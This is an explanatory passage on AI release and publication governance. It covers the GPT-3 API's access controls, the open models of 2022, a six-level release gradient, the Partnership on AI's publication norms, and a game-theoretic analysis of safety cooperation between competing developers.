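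The API also changed which risks OpenAI thought about. Its rules for GPT-3 covered medical diagnosis, sorting tweets by political sentiment, and writing articles to rank highly in search engines. OpenAI had mentioned none of these uses when it discussed GPT-2, although GPT-2 could probably have done many of them. Shevlane thinks developers focus most on the risks they can control. If he is right, outsiders should not treat a developer's list of risks as complete.

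Structured access only works while nobody offers a comparable model without restrictions. Independent researchers had published copies of GPT-2 within four to seven months, but by February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, Shevlane knew of no open model that matched it. The main obstacle was computing power. Connor Leahy, who had decided against publishing his own version of GPT-2, led an attempt to reproduce GPT-3 with EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective. He wanted to let researchers without much money study how such models work before more dangerous ones arrived. Google lent the group computers, but not enough to train a model of GPT-3's size, and by the end of 2020 the group was close to giving up. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin-mining company moving into cloud computing, offered its hardware in return for help choosing and testing it. In February 2022, EleutherAI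 published a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

Clark criticised Google in his newsletter, writing that it published principles for responsible AI while its free computing scheme helped others release models that Google did not have to answer for. A member of EleutherAI replied that the head of the scheme knew exactly what the group was doing.

An API also does nothing to stop ideas from spreading. Leahy thought that nearly all the damage from GPT-3 came from the paper, because every other laboratory learned from it that making a language model much larger would make it much more capable. Several Chinese groups later built similar models. OpenAI's staff were concerned enough about this to delay the paper, but one of them told Shevlane that the delay lasted only months and "doesn't really count".

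### Safety or revenue

When the API opened, The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology to businesses. OpenAI had listed money first among its three reasons for offering an API instead of releasing the model.

Staff accounts suggest that OpenAI had mixed motives from the start. According to one employee, the API began in early 2020 as an internal tool, because OpenAI learned more about its models when more of its staff tried them. Colleagues soon noticed that it might make a good product, and the agreement with Microsoft gave them "a slight incentive to try and make some money". Another employee saw the API as a way to finish what OpenAI had begun with GPT-2. Shevlane allows that the protection against misuse may have been a bonus of a business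 strategy, and he does not claim that OpenAI planned the API as a safety measure. He suspects, though, that OpenAI would have kept the weights private for a long time even without a product to sell.

OpenAI's evidence does not settle why it chose an API. OpenAI later told a US government agency, in a comment on open model weights, that it had released the full GPT-2 because it had not observed significant misuse. It had not observed any successful misuse when it announced GPT-3 either. The safety case for the API therefore rested on GPT-3's greater ability and the difficulty of predicting its uses. These are reasonable grounds for caution, but they could justify withholding almost any new model.

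OpenAI's second reason, that few could run the model, is partly a commercial argument too. GPT-3 was too big for a single graphics processor, so anyone running it needed many machines and engineers who could make them work together. Electricity was a minor expense. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" estimated that GPT-3 could generate 100 pages for a few cents' worth. Small businesses did gain from renting access, but universities with large computers and companies that wanted to compete with OpenAI would have gained more from the weights.

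Most of the controls served both safety and commercial purposes. Quotas and hidden probabilities made it harder to mass-produce spam and to copy a valuable product. The two motives conflicted over publicity, which OpenAI needed in order to sell access. The researchers had tried to avoid drawing attention to GPT-3, partly because they were concerned about a race towards AGI, and one of them told Shevlane that they had set out to release "just a really big, dull paper". In July 2020 early customers posted demonstrations of GPT-3 being used to write software, and searches for its name rose sharply.

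Withdrawing access created a similar tension. OpenAI could ban a whole category of product at any time, but this would harm customers who had built businesses on the API. It therefore had a reason to ask for changes instead, as it did with AI Dungeon. When several safety researchers left at the end of 2020 to found what became Anthropic, many onlookers supposed that commercial pressure was the cause and cited the API as the main example. The researchers had not publicly criticised OpenAI when Shevlane wrote.

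In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services, and said that API customers would see no change. According to Shevlane, Microsoft was then the only organisation outside OpenAI with the model itself. Microsoft was also an investor in OpenAI, and the licence makes it hard to argue that OpenAI considered only danger when deciding who could hold the weights, although a large software company may well guard a model better than a university department would.

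Revenue is the better explanation for why OpenAI launched a product in June 2020. It is a weaker explanation for why the company then refused political and adult applications from people who would presumably have paid, although avoiding scandal also helps a business.

### What researchers could and could not study

The API let OpenAI give many more researchers access than its GPT-2 partnerships had, with less risk, and some academics got access for free. From November 2021, people in approved countries could sign up without waiting, though developers still needed approval to launch a product. Users could still do less with the model through the API than they could with a downloaded copy.

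| What an outsider might want to do | With the weights | Through the GPT-3 API, early 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Run experiments | As many as the researcher's hardware allows | Up to a quota |
| See the probabilities of the next word | All of them | The top five, or more on application |
| Train the model further | By any method | On the user's own data, through OpenAI's service |
| See how its internal parts respond to a text | Yes | No |
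| Change particular weights to test what they do | Yes | No |
| Continue after the developer objects | Yes | No |

Quotas affected even simple studies. One researcher described a student who had to choose each month which experiments to run on the largest model within her quota. Free access also caused difficulty for OpenAI, because one academic group briefly became its third-biggest user and the company had to talk to the group about the cost.

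Other complaints would have applied even if OpenAI had published the weights, because it also did not share GPT-3's training data or versions of the model saved at different points in training. Without the data, outside researchers could not tell whether GPT-3 had worked out an answer or had seen it in training. OpenAI tried to remove the questions in its standard tests from the training data, but a bug left some of them in, and training the model again would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues compared scores on the full tests with scores on the questions that had no overlap, and found little difference in most cases. They also found 132 questions from one reasoning test in the training data and marked that result with an asterisk. Outsiders could not repeat these checks without the data.

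API access also made research harder to replicate. OpenAI told customers that it was constantly upgrading its technology, which suited businesses, but scientists repeating an experiment a year later would need the same model. BigScience, an open research project organised by Hugging Face, objected that companies had not designed models such as GPT-3 to be studied, and set out to build one for that purpose.

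OpenAI's defenders replied that the API supported much useful work. Academics used it to measure GPT-3's mathematical ability, its truthfulness and its bias against Muslims. Users also got much better computer code out of GPT-3 than OpenAI's own researchers had. One OpenAI employee told Shevlane that researchers who study a model's internal workings did not need the largest models, because they still understood so little about small ones. This is a fair answer for basic research, but a weaker one for anyone who wants to know why an ability appears only in a large model.

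Shevlane thinks the API served researchers better than its critics allowed, but identified another gap in what the public could learn about how people used GPT-3. OpenAI could see which products used the model and how heavily, far more than it could see with GPT-2, but it published only selected examples. Social scientists kept testing whether people believed machine-written propaganda, when statistics from OpenAI might have shown that most customers were using the model for something else, such as searching documents.

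### The open models of 2022

By the end of 2022, other developers had released their models instead of offering access only through an API. Meta let researchers download OPT-175B, which was about the size of GPT-3 and trained on public datasets. BigScience produced BLOOM, a multilingual model, with over 1,000 researchers in more than 30 working groups on topics from the choice of data to carbon emissions. These releases removed part of the barrier that had protected GPT-3, though few people had the hardware to run models that large.

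Stability AI planned to release Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from descriptions, in stages. It first let people use the model on the company's own computers and meant to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman (2023) concludes in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that a staged release needs protection against leaks from the start. She also considers sharing weights only with selected people unreliable, because researchers pass things on to one another and the developer cannot watch them all.

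Solaiman, who had moved from OpenAI to Hugging Face, proposed a scale with six levels of access because the usual choice between "open" and "closed" left out most of the decisions a developer makes.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More access over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the developer's computers | ChatGPT |
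| Cloud or API | Queries from other software, and sometimes further training | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

The levels are only roughly ordered, because staged release is a timetable during which a model can pass through several of the others. For example, OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 through a hosted interface and added an API seven months later. A developer can also restrict any middle level to approved users or open it to everyone.

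Releasing a system more openly makes it easier for outsiders to audit but harder for the developer to control how it is used. Solaiman weighs that loss of control against the political power that closed release gives developers. If only a few rich companies can build and alter the most powerful models, they also decide which uses are acceptable, often for countries and cultures that have no say. OpenAI held this kind of power when it reviewed each product built on GPT-3, however carefully its staff used it.

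She surveyed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers had become more restrictive since GPT-2. Language models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while large companies usually kept their most powerful ones closed. OpenAI most often gave partial access, and Google and DeepMind most often gave none. The fully open models came mainly from groups founded to be open, such as EleutherAI and BigScience.

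## What publication norms did the labs and the Partnership on AI propose?

OpenAI could keep GPT-3's weights on its own computers, but it had no control over what EleutherAI, Meta or BigScience published. Solaiman and colleagues had already noticed with GPT-2 that the effect of one group's decision to publish often depends on what other groups decide. Suppose ten labs can each build a system that all of them would rather keep away from criminals. Each lab may reason that one of the other nine will publish anyway, so holding back would protect nobody and lose it the credit. If all ten reason like this, the system becomes public even though none of them wanted that.

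A publication norm is a shared expectation about what to publish, when, and in what form. The Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* lists several things that can go wrong without one. A lab delays a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without any. A team withholds its training data as a precaution, and a conference that requires authors to publish their data rejects the paper. A talented young researcher avoids employers that review risky work, because publishing everything is better for a career. The list also includes a company that restricts its releases to protect its intellectual property and calls this responsibility. A norm of caution could make that last problem worse by giving the company a respectable excuse.

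### When publishing helps attackers

Whether a norm should favour caution depends on who gains more from a published result, people who would misuse it or people who would protect against misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to work out which group gains more from research that could be misused. Allan Dafoe was a political scientist at Oxford. He and Shevlane thanked Clark and Brundage for comments.

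They thought AI researchers had taken too many ideas from computer security. OpenAI had called the staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI's critics used the same analogy against it. The team behind Grover argued that attackers could easily build their own text generator, that defenders needed to study one, and that secrecy gives little security. Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped replicate GPT-2, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI waited much longer.

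According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a publication helps attackers only if they could not have got the knowledge another way and can use it. The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Who they are depends on what researchers release. A new scientific idea mostly helps strong groups that had almost reached it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it, and trained weights help those who could not have paid for the training.

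For publication to help defenders, they too must lack the knowledge and be able to use it. An effective defence must also exist, and somebody has to get it to everyone at risk. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects users less.

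Physical locks are different. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that much AI misuse resembles the locks more than the software, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People are unlikely to stop recognising each other by voice, because the habit is too useful. Software might detect a fake voice, but it would have to monitor ordinary calls and would sometimes flag genuine ones. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When Grover's developers filtered out the articles that their detector recognised, the remaining articles were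 harder to detect unless the detector was also trained on many of them. Defenders may also learn little from publication, because large platforms such as Facebook employ many AI researchers who could well make the same discovery on their own.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research would. They did not estimate the fraction, and their examples show how defences can fail but not how often they do. They also left out the general benefits of open science, including letting outsiders see what labs are working on, so researchers might be right to publish even when doing so harms security.

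They said researchers should ignore the argument that somebody else will publish anyway and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is the right question for anyone writing a norm. It is less helpful to a lab acting alone, which needs to know what other labs are doing because it bears the disadvantages of restraint whether or not they follow.

### What OpenAI recommended

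OpenAI's three recommendations came from its difficulties with GPT-2. The first was to develop frameworks for weighing the benefits of a release against its risks. Solaiman and colleagues had found it hard to assess either before publication. They wanted people from several disciplines to analyse any system that would have effects outside the AI field, but they did not propose a framework.

The second was to build infrastructure for distributed risk analysis, so that outsiders could study a model before its general release. OpenAI had negotiated each partnership separately, which would not work for large numbers of researchers. It suggested vetting people once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, and it cited the sharing of genomic data as a similar arrangement. However, every additional partner increases the chance of a leak or a hack, and private sharing can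 leave out researchers who have little computing power of their own. Solaiman and colleagues also warned about conflicts of interest when the company sharing a model has commercial plans for it. The API later made it practical for OpenAI to give many researchers access to its own models, on terms that OpenAI alone set.

The third recommendation, communication channels between organisations, dealt most directly with the problem of unilateral restraint. Labs usually keep results private until publication, and staff often sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI accepted that there were legitimate reasons for this, but said labs would need reliable ways to tell each other what they were about to release. It did not specify what they should disclose or who should run the channel. Direct contact between a few competitors would also have excluded everyone else affected, and OpenAI had already turned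 to an organisation with a wider membership.

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI on 28 September 2016, and Apple joined within months. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, wrote for DeepMind that AI needed new forms of open collaboration and accountability. The Partnership did not intend to lobby governments, according to Fortune (2016). It later called for special visas for AI researchers and opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* (2020). By 2020 it had more than 100 member organisations, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups.

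The founding companies initially funded the Partnership through multi-year grants. The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* sets out several protections against their influence. Companies' main contributions go to general costs, so that a company cannot pay for a particular project. The board must have equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, and Google and DeepMind take turns holding one seat. Directors approve the overall research strategy but do not decide the findings of individual projects.

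These rules make it hard for a company to rewrite a report it dislikes. They offer less protection when the board chooses which subjects to study, because company directors hold half the votes on strategy. Companies also still provided 53% of the Partnership on AI's revenue in 2025, and philanthropic donors provided 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

The Partnership mostly produces guidance and research. It has worked on how developers should document machine-learning systems, collected reports of AI incidents, and overseen a competition to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos) in which Facebook and Microsoft took part. Members do not have to adopt its recommendations.

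### From a dinner to six recommendations

In early March 2019, a few weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, the Partnership and OpenAI held a dinner for AI researchers. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley (2019) explain in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that the purpose was to find out whether reviewing research before publication could work. The guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company with a breakthrough to publish, such as a system that generates video or one that finds flaws in software. They had to decide what to do with the paper, the code, the training data and the trained model.

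The guests doubted that a review could permanently keep a result secret. If other labs were making similar progress, refusing to publish might delay the technology by only months or years, and a news leak could force a decision even sooner. Leibowicz and colleagues therefore suggested planning what defenders could do during the delay. Many guests also thought it was easier to change a project at the design stage than to finish it and then try to keep it secret.

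Twenty researchers answered a short survey afterwards. One group thought openness was still best in almost all cases, another saw value in review before publication, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field was going to restrict publication, every organisation should follow the same rules. The sample was small and unscientific, and people willing to discuss publication review over dinner may have been more sympathetic to it than most researchers.

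OpenAI began working with the Partnership on a longer project in June 2019. By October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, had called OpenAI a "norm entrepreneur" whose conduct had already influenced others. OpenAI was by then helping to write general rules for a kind of decision for which it was being criticized.

The project team examined how other fields handle dangerous knowledge and identified a practical difficulty in copying computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in Windows knows to tell Microsoft, but one who learns to make convincing fake video has no obvious person to tell, because the weakness is in human eyesight. Warning the people who build detectors would require identifying them first, and asking around could reveal that the technique exists.

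The Partnership on AI also listed several ways to time a release. A lab could publish in stages, fix a date in advance, or wait for an outside event, such as another group coming close to the same result. It could also promise only to reconsider on a certain date, as OpenAI had done in its first announcement of GPT-2. For difficult cases, the Partnership imagined a pool of experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, who would advise a lab without revealing its plans to competitors.

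The final product, the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, was more modest. It appeared on 6 May 2021 and makes six recommendations to three groups. Rosie Campbell of the Partnership's staff led the writing, and Brundage and Gabriel were among those who gave feedback.

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. State in each paper what is new and why the work was done, what its consequences might be, and how much computing it used |
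| Individual researchers | 2. Make it normal to discuss consequences with colleagues |
| Research leaders | 3. Review possible consequences early in a project |
| Research leaders | 4. Commend people who point out possible harms |
| Conferences and journals | 5. Have peer reviewers judge how well authors have considered the consequences |
| Conferences and journals | 6. Set up a separate review, with experts from several fields, for papers that may be too risky to publish in full |

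Most of these recommendations ask for more disclosure. Only the sixth deals directly with withholding a result, which the Partnership on AI wanted journals and conferences to do rarely. The recommendation to report computing power is partly for security, because the figure indicates how many other groups could afford to train a similar model.

The third recommendation matters most for the labs, because a company can change a project long before submitting it to a journal. Some companies already had internal reviews, but they rarely published the details, and outsiders could not tell whether the reviewers considered effects on society. The Partnership asked research leaders to describe their review methods publicly, if possible, but did not ask for anyone outside the company to check them.

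The Partnership on AI acknowledged that its proposals could cause problems. Companies might discuss minor risks to distract attention from those in their main business, and a published list of possible misuses might give criminals ideas. Researchers could also believe they had dealt with every danger when they had overlooked a serious one. The Partnership also recognised that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is being cautious or protecting a product. It suggested that authors disclose their funding and any changes their employer had made to a paper, but it had no way to enforce this.

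The sixth recommendation encouraged AI researchers to consider whether they needed something like the United States' national advisory board for biosecurity. That board is an imperfect model. It once recommended removing parts of some research but reversed its decision after the authors revised the manuscript, so nobody learned whether they would have followed the original recommendation. It also advises only one country, while AI researchers work in many.

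### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had already tried part of this programme. In 2020 it required authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, covering possible harms and benefits. The statement did not count towards the page limit.

At the Partnership on AI's meetings, some researchers said they should concentrate on scientific progress. Others felt responsible for the effects of their work but did not know how to predict them. Carina Prunkl of Oxford and several co-authors, including Dafoe, asked conferences to provide guidance and examples of good impact statements, and the Partnership endorsed the request.

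The Partnership was also concerned about repetition. Every paper that makes facial recognition slightly more accurate carries the same risk of enabling surveillance, and readers would learn little from seeing that risk restated in each one. It therefore advised authors to discuss only what their own paper adds and to cite earlier work for the rest. A small improvement would need a sentence or two, while a major advance would need a proper discussion. The Partnership acknowledged that authors could avoid the work by playing down their contribution. However, conferences reward novelty, so most authors have a strong reason to emphasize what is new in their work.

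Reviewers create a harder problem, because authors will describe fewer dangers if reviewers can reject a paper for the dangers it describes. This is why the fifth and sixth recommendations are separate. Ordinary reviewers would assess only whether the authors had thought carefully about the dangers. A different panel would decide whether the work was too dangerous, without relying on the authors' list.

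For its 2021 conference, NeurIPS introduced a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. The Partnership welcomed it because it gave authors and reviewers more structure. Researchers can complete a checklist more easily than an open-ended statement, but they can also do it with less thought, and the Partnership had warned that they would resent box-ticking.

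A conference can also influence only the papers submitted to it. Scientists can put a paper online without any review, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. University researchers need conference papers to get jobs and grants, so these rules affect them strongly, but a company launching a product can do without the conference. Many peer reviewers also work in corporate labs.

### Stanford's review board

By 2022 the debate had shifted from publishing papers to releasing models. In May, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues objected in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* to each developer setting its own release policy for foundation models, large models such as GPT-3 that developers can adapt to many uses. Microsoft, for example, gave API access only to selected academics, while Google had published only a paper about PaLM, its largest language model.

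The four Stanford scholars divided a release decision into what to release, to whom, when and how. Besides releasing weights, a developer can run an outsider's experiment on the model and send back the results, which gives the developer close control but is slow. It can also help people build their own model by publishing data and code or by paying for their computing. The scholars proposed that the timing of a release depend on conditions, such as the model passing a safety test before the general public can use it.

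They proposed a review board with members from universities, companies and civil society. It would work as follows:

1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it most wants.
2. A researcher sends in a proposal of two or three pages, which states the access needed and how the researcher will manage any risks.
3. At least three reviewers assess the proposal, one of them from the developer, and the board makes a recommendation.
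4. The developer decides. It may overrule the board, but the research community will know that it has done so.

Liang and colleagues expected norms to develop out of many such decisions, much as courts build up case law. People can more easily agree on whether a particular researcher should have a particular kind of access to a model than on how open AI should be in general. The board would also have provided the less laborious way to share models that OpenAI wanted in 2019, and let researchers whom a company distrusts argue their case to other people.

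But the developer kept most of the power, since it chose which models to offer, helped to review the proposals and had the final say. The only penalty for ignoring the board was public embarrassment, which a company could avoid by never joining. Liang and colleagues accepted the compromise because they feared that a board without developers would achieve little.

Their plan also left the original problem mostly unsolved, because it covered access for research and explicitly excluded products. A board could agree on careful conditions for studying one company's model while another company put a similar model on the internet. Brundage, Clark, Gabriel, Ganguli and Weidinger commented on the draft, so people at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind knew about the idea, but commenting did not commit their employers to anything.

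### Access Now's resignation

Doubts about the Partnership's ability to change companies arose before its publication project ended. On 13 October 2020 Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned after about a year as a member. When it joined, it had said that ethical principles could only be a first step and that binding safeguards had to follow.

In its resignation letter, Access Now said it was leaving mainly because it had seen no sign that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically, and because it thought civil society's role within the Partnership was shrinking. It also found the Partnership's publications of little use because members disagreed too deeply. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, while the Partnership had published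 educational material on facial recognition without taking a position on whether anyone should use it.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies had already made some incremental changes, and gave the deepfake competition as an example. She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but declined to name the companies it had influenced. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership chose its positions case by case, according to where it could have the most effect.

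Lyons had a reasonable point about time, but outsiders could not check her claim about influence without the companies' names. The Partnership also rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper. Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known vendors of facial recognition, while other members, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, were campaigning for bans. An organisation that seeks consensus among such members can hardly call for a ban. Publication norms were an easier subject because they did not threaten an existing business, but even there the Partnership produced only voluntary advice.

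The Partnership has continued to grow, and its latest annual report lists OpenAI, Google and DeepMind as partners, but not Anthropic. Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, all members in 2020, are also missing. The list does not include reasons, and they may not have left in protest. In December 2025 the Partnership set up a council of outside experts, partly to support its independence.

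### What remains of the norms

Releasing systems in steps has lasted better at OpenAI than any other idea from this period, and the company still described its approach as iterative deployment in 2025. The researchers surveyed in 2019 had wanted common rules, but this is OpenAI's own policy, and the company decides how long each step should last and what would stop the next one.

The Partnership has shifted its attention to systems already in use. Its 2025 annual report lists work on how developers document the effects of foundation models after release, on labelling AI-generated media, and on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Eighteen organisations have submitted case studies on how they apply its framework for synthetic media, so outsiders can examine something more specific than a promise to publish responsibly. In 2021 the Partnership had identified product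 deployment as a gap in its advice, because AI companies often don't clearly separate publishing research from launching a product.

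## Could competing developers cooperate on safety?

A lab could lose its market by testing a product for six more months, and it loses some credit if it holds back a result while its rivals publish theirs. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, examined when companies would accept that kind of risk. They counted a system as responsibly developed if most people would tolerate its risks and accept the evidence on how large those risks were. Meeting this standard requires spending on testing and research, and sometimes delaying or abandoning a product.

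### Why safety might not pay

In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make safe products. Askell and colleagues thought each of these pressures was weaker in AI.

Customers will pay more for a safer product only if they can tell which product is safer. They cannot judge the safety of aviation software for themselves, and a complex neural network is no easier to judge. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor method when a failure may be irreversible. Developers do not fully understand how their models reach decisions, so they may not know how safe their products are either, and an overconfident company can spend too little on safety without meaning to.

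Courts can make a company pay for harm, but only if someone can trace the harm to that company. If people stop trusting what they read online, no single company is to blame. A disaster might also cost more than the company owns, which gives it little reason to worry about the part it could never pay. Many of the victims would not be customers, as when a biased tool for predicting which defendants will reoffend harms the defendants rather than the court that bought it.

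Regulation can correct these failures. Microsoft had already asked for rules on facial recognition because safeguards might not pay for themselves, but in 2019 few rules dealt specifically with AI. Writing good ones would require detailed technical knowledge, and companies could move to another country to avoid them.

This analysis assumes that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues did not believe this, but assumed it to study a bad case. They also warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit could make it true.

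### What a race adds

If several companies are building similar systems and the first to finish earns the most, one might cut its testing to move faster. The others would then cut theirs to keep up. They would end up in roughly the same order, but with more dangerous products, and all of them would have preferred to keep testing. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues suggested that regulation, liability and market pressure had set a minimum standard of safety in older industries, and that AI did not yet have one.

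The argument depends on the assumption that being first is an advantage. An early leader can secure scarce data, hardware and staff, and can make it hard for customers to switch. But latecomers can copy the leader's research and see what customers want before they invest, and some economists think these advantages usually outweigh the leader's. Askell and colleagues conceded that their assumption might be false, and presented the paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios.

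Later history gives mixed evidence. Anthropic started more than five years after OpenAI, yet Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described it as winning the race even while criticising its chief executive. An early start did not decide the outcome, but companies still behave as though months matter. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, Dario Amodei called a six-week delay at Anthropic "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The 2019 analysis treats such a close race as the worst case, because cutting back slightly on safety can change who leads.

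### How much trust cooperation needs

Askell and colleagues modelled the problem as a game between two companies. A company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of safety work and defects if it does not. Two cooperating companies can still compete on everything else. For either company, the game has four possible payoffs:

- *a*, if both companies cooperate
- *b*, if it cooperates and its rival defects
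- *c*, if it defects and its rival cooperates
- *d*, if both defect

Let *p* be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that its rival will cooperate. The company should cooperate if

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

The left side is its expected payoff from being careful, and the right side is its expected payoff from cutting corners. Collecting the terms gives *p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*). Now suppose that *a* > *c* and *d* > *b*, so the company does best by doing whatever its rival does. It should then cooperate if *p* is higher than

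*p\** = (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*))

Here *d* − *b* is what a company loses by being careful when its rival is not, and *a* − *c* is what it gains by being careful when its rival is careful too. If *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2, the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or two-thirds. A company that is only 60% sure its rival will cooperate should therefore defect, even though both would be better off cooperating.

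The paper lists five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, and the other four each change a payoff. In this example, changing any of those four payoffs by one point lowers the threshold to a half.

| Factor | What changes | Threshold in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | Still 2/3, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside: mutual care is worth more | *a* rises from 4 to 5 | 1/2 |
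| Low exposure: being the only careful company costs less | *b* rises from 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage: exploiting a careful rival earns less | *c* falls from 3 to 2 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside: a careless race is worse for both | *d* falls from 2 to 1 | 1/2 |

(A footnote in the paper has *b* and *c* the wrong way round. It states that a company has more reason to cooperate as *c* rises and *b* falls, which contradicts the paper's own inequality.)

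Trust is not always enough. If *b* returns to 0 and *c* rises to 5, a company whose rival cooperates earns 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If the rival defects, the company earns 2 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. It should therefore defect even if it is certain that its rival will cooperate. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the companies can escape it only if something changes the payoffs. In the earlier example, a stag hunt (named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together), a credible promise may be enough. Askell and colleagues left open whether AI companies face a collective action problem and how bad it would be.

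Cooperation can be the better choice if the two companies in the prisoner's dilemma play repeatedly and each will stop cooperating for good once the other defects. A company that defects gains one point now but loses two in every later round, so cooperating is better as long as the chance of another round is always above one in three. Askell and colleagues therefore thought that a single-round game made the prospects for cooperation look too bleak. But they also noted that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round, since legal and market penalties might come too late. A lab that expects AGI soon has less reason to worry about retaliation from its rivals.

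The model also has only two players. Suppose a company has five rivals, thinks each has an independent 90% chance of cooperating, and expects a single defector to spoil the arrangement. The chance that all five cooperate is 59%, which is below the two-thirds it needs to cooperate itself. With only one such rival, the chance would be 90%, and the company would cooperate.

Defection is also harder to recognise than the model implies, as Askell and colleagues acknowledged. Companies can invest more or less in safety, can neglect it by mistake, and can disagree about whether someone has broken a vague promise. A company that wrongly suspects its rival may retaliate and destroy an arrangement that was working.

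### Four strategies

The first strategy was to correct mistaken beliefs, such as the idea that companies can safely ignore the risks or that their interests conflict more than they do. Public commitments help because each signatory knows that the others have signed. The paper's example was the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, whose signatories committed to avoiding an arms race. Askell and colleagues thought all four strategies would help with at least one factor and were unlikely to do much harm to the rest. That is doubtful for the first strategy, because a company that learns a technical lead is worth more than it thought has more reason to defect.

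The second was joint research on problems that all developers share, such as creating shared datasets for safety work, agreeing on benchmarks, or building defences against synthetic media. This makes safety work cheaper and lets each company see what the others are doing. Joint research is difficult when the useful data or code is closely tied to a product. In 2023 leading developers set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for shared safety work.

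The third strategy was openness. A developer can explain its release decisions, let visitors into the lab, or pay outsiders who find flaws. Askell and colleagues advised companies to open up gradually, each in response to the others, so that none risks much at any one step. Openness builds trust only if outsiders can check what they are told, a problem that Brundage and others addressed the following year.

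These three strategies mostly help companies that would cooperate if they trusted one another. The fourth, rewards and penalties, can also work in a prisoner's dilemma. If a regulator in the example with *c* = 5 imposed a two-point fine on any company that cut corners, cutting corners would earn 3 against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. Being careful would then never be worse and would usually be better. Askell and colleagues also suggested praise and criticism, pressure from customers, and early access to the newest computing hardware for companies that behave well.

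A company that wanted to avoid regulation would have welcomed much of the paper, which explains at length why regulating AI is difficult and proposes more self-regulation. Askell and colleagues noted that industries sometimes regulate themselves to pre-empt the government, but their evidence favours a role for the state. They compared the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice, with Responsible Care, a programme run by the American chemical industry. Researchers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and impose real penalties, while Responsible Care has no such backing. The model would predict this difference, but two industries are too few to prove that government backing explains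 it.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The Charter's promise to assist a rival that was close to building AGI was a more drastic remedy. Askell and colleagues cited it as a way for leading companies to avoid a harmful race. If a careful company in the lead believed the promise, it could slow down without expecting OpenAI to overtake it.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing was hard to rely on, though. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a project shared its values and how close the project was to success, and it left the details to "case-by-case agreements". The two-year trigger was a forecast, which rivals could dispute indefinitely. After 2019, OpenAI also had investors who would lose money if it stopped competing.

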